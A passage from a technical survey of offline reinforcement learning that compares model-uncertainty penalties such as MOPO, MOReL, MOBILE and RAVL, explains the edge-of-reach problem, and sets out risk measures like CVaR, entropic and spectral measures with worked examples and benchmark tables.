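$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],$$

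and these errors add up along the simulated path:

$$J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat M,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t+1}\, G(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

An offline learner cannot compute $G$, because it does not know the true environment. Suppose, however, that $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and that a constant $c$ converts this distance into a difference in value. The penalised reward is then

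$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \gamma c,$$

and a policy's penalised return in the learned model never exceeds its true return. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the penalised return satisfies

$$J_M(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \big[\, J_M(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi) \,\big],$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the path that $\pi$ takes in the learned model. One $\lambda\epsilon_u$ is the penalty itself, and the other allows for the model undervaluing $\pi$. For the behaviour policy $\epsilon_u$ should be small, since the models learned from its data. The learned policy should therefore do about as well as the behaviour policy or better, and it can leave the data wherever the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

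The theoretical penalty is severe. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, values lie between −100 and 100. If a model puts 1% of its probability on the wrong next states, its estimate of the next value can be off by up to 2. The penalty is then $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$, almost twice the largest possible reward.

Yu and colleagues have no valid bound $u$ in practice, so they use the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate lacks theoretical guarantees, and they tune $\lambda$ by hand. In their experiments on 12 D4RL datasets, MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, the same algorithm without a penalty, and 4.1 for soft actor-critic, which uses no model. The penalty raised the mean score on 11 datasets, though often by less than the variation between runs. On the remaining dataset, medium-expert Hopper, it lowered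 the score from 56.0 to 23.7.

MOPO did best in a test that required behaviour absent from the data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a HalfCheetah robot learning to run and relabelled them with rewards for jumping. The best recorded episode had a return of 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO reached 4,017, MBPO 2,971, and the best model-free method 1,070.

### MOReL's halt state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. Let $f_i(s,a)$ be the next state that model $i$ predicts on average. A pair counts as unknown if the largest gap between any two models,

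$$\max_{i,j}\, \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert_2,$$

exceeds a threshold. In the learned environment, an unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. MOPO's penalty is softer, and Yu and colleagues see an advantage in that: a policy can take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar ground. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the absorbing state but gives it a reward of 0. Halting is then a penalty only if the policy would otherwise have gone on to earn a positive return.

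MOReL's guarantee depends on how soon the best policy enters unknown territory. If the planner finds the best policy in the modified environment and the distribution of starting states is known, then

$$J_M(\pi^*) - J_M(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big].$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\alpha$ is the largest model error on any known pair, and $T$ is the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is 73 if $T = 100$ but only 1.3 if $T = 500$. The first term is very sensitive to model error, since an $\alpha$ of 0.001 makes it 39.6.

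Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in the learned model without the halt state. At first these policies did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, but on three of four robots their returns could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With the halt state, training was stable, and the return in the learned environment never rose far above the return in the real one. MOReL averaged 64.4 on D4RL. Part of its lead over MOPO may come from the planner, because MOReL trains its policy with a policy-gradient method, while MOPO uses soft actor-critic.

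### Predicted noise, disagreement and disagreement about value

Sun et al. (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the penalty to the Bellman target instead of the reward. Their method, MOBILE, has each model $i$ compute its own target for the same state and action,

$$y_i(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P_i}\big[\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\,\big],$$

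and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of these targets. Sun et al. call MOPO's penalty a loose bound on the error that matters, the error in the Bellman update, and report that theirs comes much closer to it.

Two actions show what each penalty measures. The first moves the agent to position 0 or 10 with equal probability. Every model has learned this, so each predicts a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. The second action is missing from the data. Half of the models predict that it leads to position 0 and half predict position 10, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The critic values position 0 at 20 and position 10 at 40.

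| Method | Quantity penalised | Random but well-known action | Untried action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | largest predicted standard deviation | 5 | 0.1 |
| MOReL | largest gap between predicted means | 0 | 10 |
| MOBILE | standard deviation of the models' targets | 0 | 9.9 |

MOPO's measure is aleatoric in form, while MOReL and MOBILE respond to epistemic uncertainty. If both predicted positions had the same value, the models' disagreement would no longer affect the decision, so MOBILE's penalty on the untried action would fall to 0, but MOReL would still halt.

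Yu and colleagues wanted their measure to cover both kinds of uncertainty. A later method, 1R2R, uses a risk measure for the same purpose. MOPO can work on D4RL because the simulated robots are deterministic. A well-fitted model predicts almost no noise there, so a large predicted standard deviation usually indicates a poor fit. In a random environment, MOPO would keep penalising an action with variable outcomes, however much data it had on that action. It could also fail to penalise an untried action if every model predicted the wrong outcome with a small standard deviation.

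### Carrying model uncertainty over many steps

MOPO adds up its penalties as if every model error changed the return in the same direction, but independent errors partly cancel. For example, over 100 undiscounted steps with independent, zero-mean errors of size 1, the penalties sum to 100, while the standard deviation of the total error is 10.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, derive a Bellman equation for this smaller quantity. Let $U(s)$ be the variance of a state's value across the posterior over environments. Then

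$$U(s) = \gamma^2 u(s) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim \bar P}\big[\,U(s')\,\big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the average of the possible dynamics. The discount factor appears squared because halving an error divides its variance by four. The local uncertainty $u(s)$ is the total variance of the next state's value minus the part due to chance:

$$u(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a,s' \sim \pi,\bar P}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s' \sim \pi,P}\big[V^{P}(s')\big]\Big],$$

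with $V^P$ for the value function in environment $P$ and $\bar V$ for its average over the posterior.

Suppose a state leads either to a prize worth 10 or to nothing, and the probability of the prize is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. The average probability is 50%, so the total variance is 25. With either probability, randomness in the outcome gives a variance of 21, so $u = 25 - 21 = 4$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the epistemic variance of the state's value is therefore 3.92. An earlier state that always leads to this one has no local uncertainty, but its value has an epistemic variance of 3.84 because it depends on the later state's value.

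The equation is exact if learning about one state-action pair gives no information about any other, and if no state occurs twice in an episode. Adding a step counter to the state can satisfy the second assumption. Neural networks violate the first because they generalise from one pair to another. An earlier version of the equation gave only an upper bound on the variance because it subtracted too little of the randomness. In a small example by Luis and colleagues, the true variance was 15.7 and the earlier bound was 21.3.

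The offline algorithm, QU-SAC, departs from the exact equation. It trains five environment models and gives each its own critic, which learns from an equal mix of recorded data and rollouts in that model. Estimates of the local uncertainty $u$ were often tiny, around 0.001, which made it hard to train a network on them, so QU-SAC uses the variance among the critics instead. Another network adds up this variance over future steps, and the policy maximises the average value minus the square root of that sum.

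The table gives average scores on 12 D4RL datasets. In the right-hand column, each critic is replaced by the minimum of two.

| Penalty | One critic | Minimum of two critics |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| MOPO's predicted noise | 52.1 | 66.8 |
| variance among critics | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| variance among critics, carried over steps | 70.4 | 70.2 |

With one critic, accumulating the variance over many steps raised the average by almost 15 points. But the critics' variance already describes long-run values, so accumulating it counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. If the variance were $v$ everywhere, the extra network would converge to about $49v$, and the penalty, which scales with the square root of the variance, would be seven times as large. Luis and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight, so the gain may come from a heavier penalty rather than from tracking uncertainty over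 time.

Taking the minimum of two critics raised the unpenalised score by 22 points, and adding a penalty then raised it by at most 2 more points. The comparison with MOPO also depends on the implementation. The original MOPO code averaged 49.4 on the same version of the datasets, 17 points below the implementation by Luis and colleagues.

### The edge-of-reach problem

If penalties on model uncertainty corrected for model errors, a better model should need a smaller penalty and a perfect model none. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The simulators are deterministic, so a perfect model predicts no noise and the members of an ensemble would not disagree. The penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE are therefore all zero, which makes the three methods the same algorithm within this shared procedure.

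On the medium Walker2d data, the score fell from 87.7 for MOBILE with learned models to 7.2 with the true dynamics. Across nine datasets, the average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Performance collapsed on all three Walker2d datasets and two of the three Hopper datasets, but two of the three HalfCheetah scores barely changed.

The cause is the short rollouts. Suppose the dataset covers positions 0, 1 and 2 in a corridor, each action moves the agent one position left or right, and rollouts last three steps. No policy can reach position 5 before the last step, so position 5 appears in the training data only as a next state. Its estimated value enters the target for position 4, but no update corrects that estimate because no simulated transition starts from position 5. If all true values are 0 and the critic's estimate for position 5 is 100, Bellman updates raise the value of moving right to 99 at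 position 4, 98 at position 3 and 97 at position 2.

Sims and colleagues use the term edge-of-reach for states that some policy can reach at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier. Rollouts let the agent try unfamiliar actions, which removes the usual problem of offline learning for actions, but the same problem then arises for these states. The policy moves towards the states that the critic overrates, as it otherwise would towards overrated untried actions.

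The theory behind MOPO does not account for this because it assumes that the policy trains on complete episodes in the learned model. Sims and colleagues used rollouts of one or five steps in their experiments, while a full episode can last 1,000 steps.

The simulated rewards also suggest that model error was not the main cause of the inflated value estimates. Without a penalty, value estimates on the medium-expert Walker2d data exceeded $10^{10}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, values that large would require rewards of around $10^8$ per step, but the agent's average reward was 3.96 under both the learned model and the true dynamics.

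Sims and colleagues isolated the effect in a small simulation where an agent moves on a plane with known dynamics and rollouts last 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance rose for about 25 rounds of training, then declined as the policy began to head for poorly estimated regions. The final policy went to an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Repeating the training with the correct values inserted at edge-of-reach states solved the problem completely, although this affected only 0.4% of the states in training.

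### RAVL's pessimism about values

In real tasks, nobody knows the correct values to insert. Sims and colleagues propose reach-aware value learning (RAVL), which drops the penalty on model uncertainty and takes the minimum over an ensemble of critics, with the diversity term from EDAC. Ten critics were enough on 11 of 12 datasets, and the other needed 30.

Taking the minimum over the critics has a different effect here than in model-free learning. EDAC trains its critics on recorded actions, so they disagree about actions that the behaviour policy would not have taken. RAVL trains its critics largely on rollouts in which the current policy chose the actions, so they disagree mainly about states from which no rollout continues. RAVL's policy can therefore depart further from the recorded behaviour.

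In the table, the first score in each pair comes from training with a learned model and the second from training with the true dynamics.

| Dataset | MOBILE | RAVL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 → 72.2 | 78.7 → 76.4 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 → 17.2 | 90.6 → 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 → 71.5 | 103.1 → 101.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 → 7.2 | 86.3 → 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 → 7.7 | 115.5 → 103.5 |
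| average of nine datasets | 96.7 → 38.5 | 93.8 → 96.0 |

With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 across all 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, 76.0 for EDAC and 70.3 for MOPO. Its lead over EDAC comes entirely from HalfCheetah, where it averaged 72.5 to EDAC's 65.5. On six of the eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets, tuning selected one-step rollouts mixed equally with real data, which limits how much the model can affect the results.

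RAVL does nearly as well as MOBILE on D4RL without penalising model uncertainty, which implies that dynamics penalties worked on these benchmarks largely for a reason other than the stated one. Models tend to be less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so a penalty on model uncertainty happens to lower values in roughly the right places. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance among RAVL's critics was only 0.49 on one Hopper dataset, 0.43 on a Walker2d dataset and 0.27 on a HalfCheetah dataset.

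The results of Luis and colleagues point to the same conclusion, since a second critic made penalties on model uncertainty nearly redundant. But the unpenalised algorithm that failed for Sims and colleagues also used two critics, so the results don't fit perfectly. Luis and colleagues simulated 15 steps at a time and trained separate critics for each model, and either difference might explain why their unpenalised algorithm did not collapse.

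### Where model error may still matter

Sims and colleagues limit their conclusion to environments like these. Models of the D4RL robots are very accurate over short rollouts, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates. Model errors may matter more elsewhere, and for those cases Sims and colleagues suggest combining RAVL with a dynamics penalty. They did this on a benchmark where the agent sees only camera images, because keeping the penalty improved performance. RAVL averaged 37.6 there and the method it extends averaged 35.5, a small difference given the variation between runs.

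The test with true dynamics is also weaker evidence about MOReL as Kidambi and colleagues ran it. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the claim that MOReL does not need severely shortened rollouts. The halt state also helps because its value is fixed, so a rollout that ends there does not rely on a critic's estimate of future return, although one that runs out of steps still does.

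The later paper *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* extends the edge-of-reach analysis to justify the long rollouts of its method, NEUBAY. But adding a penalty on model disagreement nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on the medium Hopper data. Long rollouts had already reduced the edge-of-reach problem there, so the penalty may have been correcting real model errors.

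*VIPO* criticises heuristic uncertainty estimates as unreliable and adds a term for inconsistency in value estimates to the model's training objective. Training therefore penalises errors that affect values as well as errors in predicting the next state. VIPO averaged 83.6 on D4RL locomotion, the highest of the methods in NEUBAY's comparison. With short rollouts, a more accurate model can still help or hurt, depending on how the algorithm values the states where the rollouts end.

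## Return variance and other measures of risk

Most of the penalties so far respond to missing data. A risk-averse agent avoids randomness in the return itself, however much data it has. It prefers a machine that always pays 5 coins to the erratic one, which pays 0 or 10, even though both have the same expected return. The machines differ only in their return distributions, the probabilities of the possible returns, so a risk-averse objective must depend on more than the mean.

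### The mean-variance objective

The simplest such objective subtracts a multiple of the variance:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the risk aversion. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as extending Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory to sequences of decisions.

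To optimise it, an algorithm needs the variance of the return from each state and action. Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, give a short derivation of a Bellman equation for this variance. Let $G$ be the return from $(s,a)$ and $G'$ the return from the next pair $(s',a')$, so that $G = r + \gamma G'$. Subtracting $Q(s,a)$ from both sides gives

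$$G - Q(s,a) = \delta + \gamma\big(G' - Q(s',a')\big), \qquad \delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Now square both sides and take the average. The cross term vanishes: once the reward and the next pair are known, $\delta$ is a fixed number, and $G'$ still averages $Q(s',a')$. What remains is

$$\sigma^2(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,\delta^2 + \gamma^2 \sigma^2(s',a')\,\big].$$

For a single pull of the erratic machine, $\delta$ is 5 or −5 and the variance is 25. For two pulls at $\gamma = 0.99$, the variance is $25 + 0.98 \times 25 = 49.5$. The equation has the same form as the one Luis and colleagues use for epistemic variance, but its local term measures chance. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, every $\delta$ is 0, so the variance is also 0.

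This holds only for the correct Q-function. If a machine always pays 5 and the critic's estimate is 8, then $\delta = -3$, and the equation gives a variance of 9, although the true variance is 0. Errors in an offline critic can therefore be mistaken for randomness in the return.

### A free gamble that scores below nothing

A variance penalty counts returns above the mean as well as those below it. At $\beta = 0.3$, an equal chance of 0 or 10 coins scores $5 - 0.3 \times 25 = -2.5$, while a sure 0 scores 0. The agent therefore chooses the sure 0, even though the gamble never returns less.

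A bigger prize makes this worse. With a prize of $x$ coins, the score is $0.5x - 0.075x^2$, which peaks at a prize of 3.33 coins and is negative above 6.67. The agent's decision also depends on the units. In units of ten coins, the original gamble has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, so with the same $\beta$ it scores 0.425 and the agent accepts it.

Penalising the standard deviation removes the dependence on units but not the main defect, which is that the objective can prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse. A 10% chance of 10 coins, with nothing otherwise, has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, so it scores below a guaranteed 0 whenever the penalty weight exceeds one third.

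### CVaR, entropic and spectral measures

Other risk measures avoid this. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) defines it for costs through an optimisation problem. For returns, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{t}\Big\{\, t - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(t - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

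At level 0.8, CVaR is the average of the worst 80% of outcomes. For the erratic machine, these are the 50% chance of 0 and 30 percentage points of the chance of 10, so the CVaR is $0.3 \times 10/0.8 = 3.75$. At level 1, CVaR is the mean.

The entropic measure gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight:

$$\rho_\theta(G) = -\tfrac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta G}\big].$$

For small $\theta$, this is approximately the mean minus $\theta/2$ times the variance, so $\theta = 0.6$ corresponds to the weight of 0.3 above. The two objectives differ more when the possible gains or losses are large.

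Spectral measures are weighted averages of the quantiles $F^{-1}(u)$ of the return, with weights that never increase from the worst outcome to the best:

$$\rho_\phi(G) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

CVaR is the case where $\phi$ equals $1/\alpha$ up to level $\alpha$ and 0 beyond it. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) uses a smoother version, $\phi(u) = (k+1)(1-u)^k$, which gives every outcome some weight.

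| Measure | Fair chance of 0 or 10 | Fair chance of 0 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| mean | 5 | 10 |
| mean minus 0.3 × variance | −2.5 | −20 |
| CVaR at level 0.8 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| entropic, $\theta = 0.6$ | 1.151 | 1.155 |
| spectral, $k = 2$ | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Only the variance penalty ranks either gamble below a sure 0. The table also shows a weakness of CVaR at low levels, where it assigns both gambles the same value as a sure 0.

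### Coherent measures

A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms, which *SENTINEL* (2021) lists. For returns, they amount to the following:

- An option that never does worse than another does not score lower.
- Adding a sure amount to every outcome adds that amount to the score.
- Doubling every outcome doubles the score, and likewise for other multiples.
- Two options held together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores, because bad luck in one may meet good luck in the other.

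The last axiom rewards diversification. At level 0.5, one play of the erratic machine has a CVaR of 0, while two independent plays together have a CVaR of 5.

CVaR and spectral measures are coherent, as *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) notes. The mean-variance objective satisfies only the second axiom. The entropic measure satisfies the first two but fails the third, since doubling the stakes raises its score only from 1.151 to 1.155. *RASR* (2022) places the entropic measure in the wider class of convex risk measures, which replaces the last two axioms with a weaker one. Failing the third axiom is not obviously a fault. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) points out that risk may grow out of proportion to the stakes, as it does for someone who could survive losing half their savings but not all of them.

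### The worst case over reweighted probabilities

Every coherent measure has a second description, its dual form. It is the lowest expected return over a set $\mathcal{U}$ of ways to reweight the probabilities:

$$\rho(G) = \min_{\xi \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\big[\,\xi\, G\,\big].$$

Each $\xi$ multiplies the outcome probabilities by non-negative factors that average 1. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) states the theorem that a risk measure is coherent if and only if some set of such $\xi$ produces it.

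For CVaR, the set allows any factors up to $1/\alpha$. At level 0.8 the cap is 1.25, so the worst reweighting raises the probability of getting 0 coins from 50% to 62.5%. The expected payout is then $0.375 \times 10 = 3.75$, as before. The entropic measure has a similar form, but it allows any reweighting and adds a penalty that grows with the reweighting's distance from the true probabilities. For the erratic machine at $\theta = 0.6$, the worst reweighting cuts the chance of the prize to 0.25%. The expected payout is then 0.02 coins and the penalty is 1.13, for a total of 1.15.

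Other risk measures can also be built from CVaR. *Robust Optimal Control Using Conditional Risk Mappings in Infinite Horizon* (2018) cites a theorem by Kusuoka that every coherent risk measure that depends only on the return distribution is the worst case over a set of mixtures of CVaRs at different levels.

The dual form resembles full pessimism, which maximises the return in the worst plausible environment. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats risk-averse decision processes as one of several models connected to worst-case planning. However, the set of plausible environments shrinks as data accumulate, while $\mathcal{U}$ stays the same size because it represents an attitude to risk when the probabilities are known.

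### Three quantities called variance

Papers on reinforcement learning use "variance" for at least three things. The first is the spread of returns, which $\sigma^2(s,a)$ describes. The second is the spread of estimates of the expected return, which depends on the data and which ensemble disagreement is meant to approximate. The third is the noise in the Bellman target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, which varies with the reward and the next state even when the critic is fixed.

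Consider 100 pulls of the erratic machine without discounting. The table gives all three as standard deviations, in coins.

| Quantity | 1,000 recorded pulls | 100,000 recorded pulls |
|---|---|---|
| return of the 100-pull game | 50 | 50 |
| one-step Bellman target | 5 | 5 |
| estimate of the game's expected return | 15.8 | 1.6 |

Return variance and estimation error both depend on target noise. Unrolling the recursion shows that the variance of the return is the discounted sum of the target variances at each step, here $100 \times 25 = 2{,}500$. Estimation error is the target's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of records. With 1,000 records, this is the 0.16 coins calculated earlier for one pull, or about 16 coins over the game's 100 pulls.

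*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) is an online method that penalises only target noise. A single critic predicts the mean and standard deviation of the one-step target, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple of that standard deviation in both the critic's and the actor's updates. The penalty is mainly meant to control overestimation, and risk aversion is a by-product. Özalp rejects epistemic penalties because they discourage exploration, an objection that does not apply offline. An offline version would still need some other protection against missing data.

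### Using outcome noise to sharpen a pessimistic penalty

Because noisy outcomes make averages less reliable, a pessimistic agent can use outcome variance without being averse to chance. Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, do this in an algorithm called variance-aware pessimistic value iteration. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action. Working backwards from the last step of the episode, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

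1. On one half of the data, estimate the variance of the next state's value for each state and action, by fitting both the value and its square.
2. On the other half, fit the Bellman update by least squares, dividing each record's squared error by its estimated variance.
3. Subtract a penalty that is large where the reweighted data are thin, and choose the action with the highest result.

The reweighting matters when some records are much noisier than others. Suppose 100 records of a quantity have noise with standard deviation 1 and another 100 have noise with standard deviation 5. A plain average of all 200 has a standard error of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.10 from using only the less noisy records. The weighted average of all 200 has a standard error of 0.098.

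In problems with few enough states to list, the main term of the bound is a sum of terms of the form $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r + V^*)/N}$ along the best policy's path, where $V^*$ is the value of the next state under the best policy. Compared with the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues, this improves the bound's dependence on episode length $H$ by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, or 10 for episodes of 100 steps. In a fully deterministic environment, the main term disappears and the loss shrinks as $1/K$ for $K$ episodes instead of $1/\sqrt{K}$, if we ignore the floor of 1 that the algorithm puts on its variance estimates. The theorem requires data that cover every feature direction, a stronger condition than coverage of the best policy alone.

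The algorithm still maximises expected return. Given a choice between a sure 4.9 coins and the erratic machine, which averages 5, an agent with a penalty of two standard errors takes the sure amount until it has about 10,000 records of the machine, then switches to the machine. A mean-variance agent with any $\beta$ above 0.004 takes the 4.9 coins however much data it has.

### Variance penalties tested on fixed datasets

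*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) notes that only a few works learn risk-averse policies from datasets. One offline method that penalises variance is not among them in any real sense, because its variance is not about chance. Islam, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularization*, subtract

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\omega(s,a)\,r(s,a)\,\big], \qquad \omega(s,a) = \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)},$$

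where $d_\pi$ and $d_{\mathcal{D}}$ are the frequencies of a state-action pair under the policy and in the dataset. This is the variance, across recorded steps, of single rewards weighted by how much more often the policy would take that step. Islam and colleagues state that they leave out the randomness of the environment.

The penalised variance can be well above zero even when the return is certain. Suppose every reward is 1. If the data contain pair A 90% of the time and pair B 10%, and the policy reverses these shares, the penalised variance is 7.1. Now suppose the policy matches the data exactly and the reward alternates predictably between 0 and 2. The penalised variance is then 1. The penalty mainly discourages departures from the dataset, so it belongs with the policy constraints. It is also related to estimation error, because averaging $\omega r$ over $N$ independent records estimates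 the policy's mean reward with a variance equal to the penalised variance divided by $N$. But the penalty omits the division by $N$, so more data do not reduce it.

The method estimates $\omega$, uses it to modify the rewards and then runs an existing offline algorithm on them. With BCQ, the penalty raised the score on 15 of 18 D4RL datasets and the average from 34.3 to 38.7. The largest gain was on the medium Hopper data, from 57.8 to 71.2. The results table gives no error margins. Islam and colleagues present the method as particularly useful for randomly collected data, but they report no improvement on such data. All the scores are average returns, so they don't show whether the method reduces risk.

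Kang and Kwon's method, VAN-Flow, uses the return distribution. A generative policy proposes several actions that resemble those in the data, a distributional critic predicts the returns of each, and the agent takes the action with the highest score under a discretised form of their spectral measure. The critic's targets add up several recorded rewards before bootstrapping. Those rewards depend on the later actions of the policies that collected the data, so the predicted spread reflects both chance and differences in skill between those policies. Kang and Kwon therefore describe their aim as finding reliable actions rather than encoding a preference for safety.

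They compared five scoring rules on three maze tasks from OGBench, a newer offline benchmark, and kept everything else the same. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Scoring rule | Humanoid, large maze | Ant, teleport maze | Ant, large maze, exploratory data |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean | 77 | 38 | 84 |
| CVaR | 83 | 54 | 2 |
| entropic | 79 | 44 | 86 |
| mean-variance | 80 | 46 | 85 |
| spectral type, $k = 2$ | 87 | 71 | 93 |

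Giving bad outcomes more weight usually raised the average success rate, which benefits even someone indifferent to risk. CVaR's collapse on the exploratory data fits the weakness in the coin table, because the worst outcomes of every action look alike when most recorded attempts fail. However, CVaR at level 1 is the mean, which succeeded 84% of the time, so the search for the best level evidently stopped well short of 1. Kang and Kwon describe the rule in the entropic row as a penalty on entropy, which is different from the entropic risk measure.

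Their discretised rule is also a crude approximation of the exact measure when there are few possible outcomes. It gives the best outcome no weight, so an equal chance of 0 or 10 scores 0 instead of 1.25. With the trained critics, which spread probability over many values, the rule and the exact measure led to the same action in 96.9% of states.

### Variance penalties tested by interaction

The variance-penalised actor-critic of Jain and colleagues optimises the mean-variance objective directly. It trains a second critic on the recursion for the return variance $\sigma^2$, and the policy maximises $Q - \beta\sigma^2$. In a test on a four-room grid, one patch of floor gave random rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 50. The agent trained without the penalty crossed the patch, while the penalised agent took another hallway with little loss of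 average return.

On simulated robots, the penalty cut the variance of the return by 93% on HalfCheetah, 39% on Hopper and 24% on Walker2d. Mean returns fell by 12%, 16% and 14%, respectively. Since these simulators are deterministic, the variance comes from the policy's randomness and small differences in starting position.

Jain and colleagues also give a version that learns from another policy's actions, though they did not test it on a fixed dataset. To correct for the difference between the policies, it weights later returns by $\rho$, the ratio of their action probabilities, and the variance recursion uses the square of this ratio. Suppose the next state offers two actions that both lead to a return of 10, the behaviour policy picks each half the time, and the learned policy always picks the first. Then $\rho$ is 2 or 0, the weighted return is 20 or 0, and the recursion gives a variance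 of 100 even though the return is certain. Offline, a penalty on this variance would partly measure distance from the data, as Islam and colleagues' penalty does.

Panda and colleagues remove the second critic. One of their estimators, random scaling, tracks how much each Q-value has moved around its running average during training. The other keeps ten copies of the Q-table, trains each on a random half of the transitions, and takes the variance across copies. Their stated objective is mean-variance, but both estimators measure the spread of value estimates. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty be bounded, so it does not show that the penalty tracks the variance of returns.

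In a grid with a patch of random rewards, random scaling nevertheless lowered return variance from about 3,000 to 500, with a similar average return. Random rewards make the training targets noisy, which keeps the estimates changing. Unstable estimates are therefore a fairly reliable sign of random rewards when the agent can explore freely.

In a second test, on the production of superconducting wire, Panda and colleagues fitted a simulator to 58,240 factory measurements, added noise using their own formula, and trained the agent by interaction with the simulator. The agent therefore did not learn from a fixed dataset, and the risk it avoided came from the noise the researchers had added.

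| Penalty weight | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.8 | 6.78 | 50.8 |
| 0.01 | 56.6 | 2.52 | 52.6 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 4.16 | 53.4 |

Panda and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.01, which gave the least variable returns. A weight of 1 gave a higher mean return and better worst outcomes, although its returns varied more. Someone who cared about bad episodes would therefore choose a weight of 1, which selecting for the lowest variance would rule out.

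Neither estimator would protect an offline agent from missing data. In the tabular version, an action that never appears in the dataset never receives an update. Its Q-value stays at its starting point, and the ten copies, which start out identical, stay identical for that action, so both penalties on it would be zero.

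## Bellman updates that account for risk

CVaR and the other risk measures reduce a complete distribution of returns to one number. A learning algorithm builds its value estimates one step at a time, so it needs a way to apply a risk measure inside the Bellman update.

### An adversary inside the update

The ordinary Bellman update averages the next state's value over the transition probabilities. A risk-averse version replaces this average with a coherent risk measure, which in dual form is the lowest average over a set $\mathcal{U}$ of reweightings. For the best possible policy, the equation becomes

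$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\xi \in \mathcal{U}} \sum_{s'} \xi(s')\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \,\Big].$$

The risk-averse update evaluates each action as if an adversary saw it and then shifted the next-state probabilities within a set limit. For CVaR at level $\alpha$, the adversary may multiply each probability by at most $1/\alpha$, and the adjusted probabilities must still sum to 1.

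Suppose an action leads to states worth 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The ordinary average is 7.5. At level 0.5, the adversary can at most double each probability. It doubles the two worst, to 0.2 and 0.6, and leaves 0.2 for the best state, so the action is worth 5. At level 0.1, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst state, and the action is worth 0.

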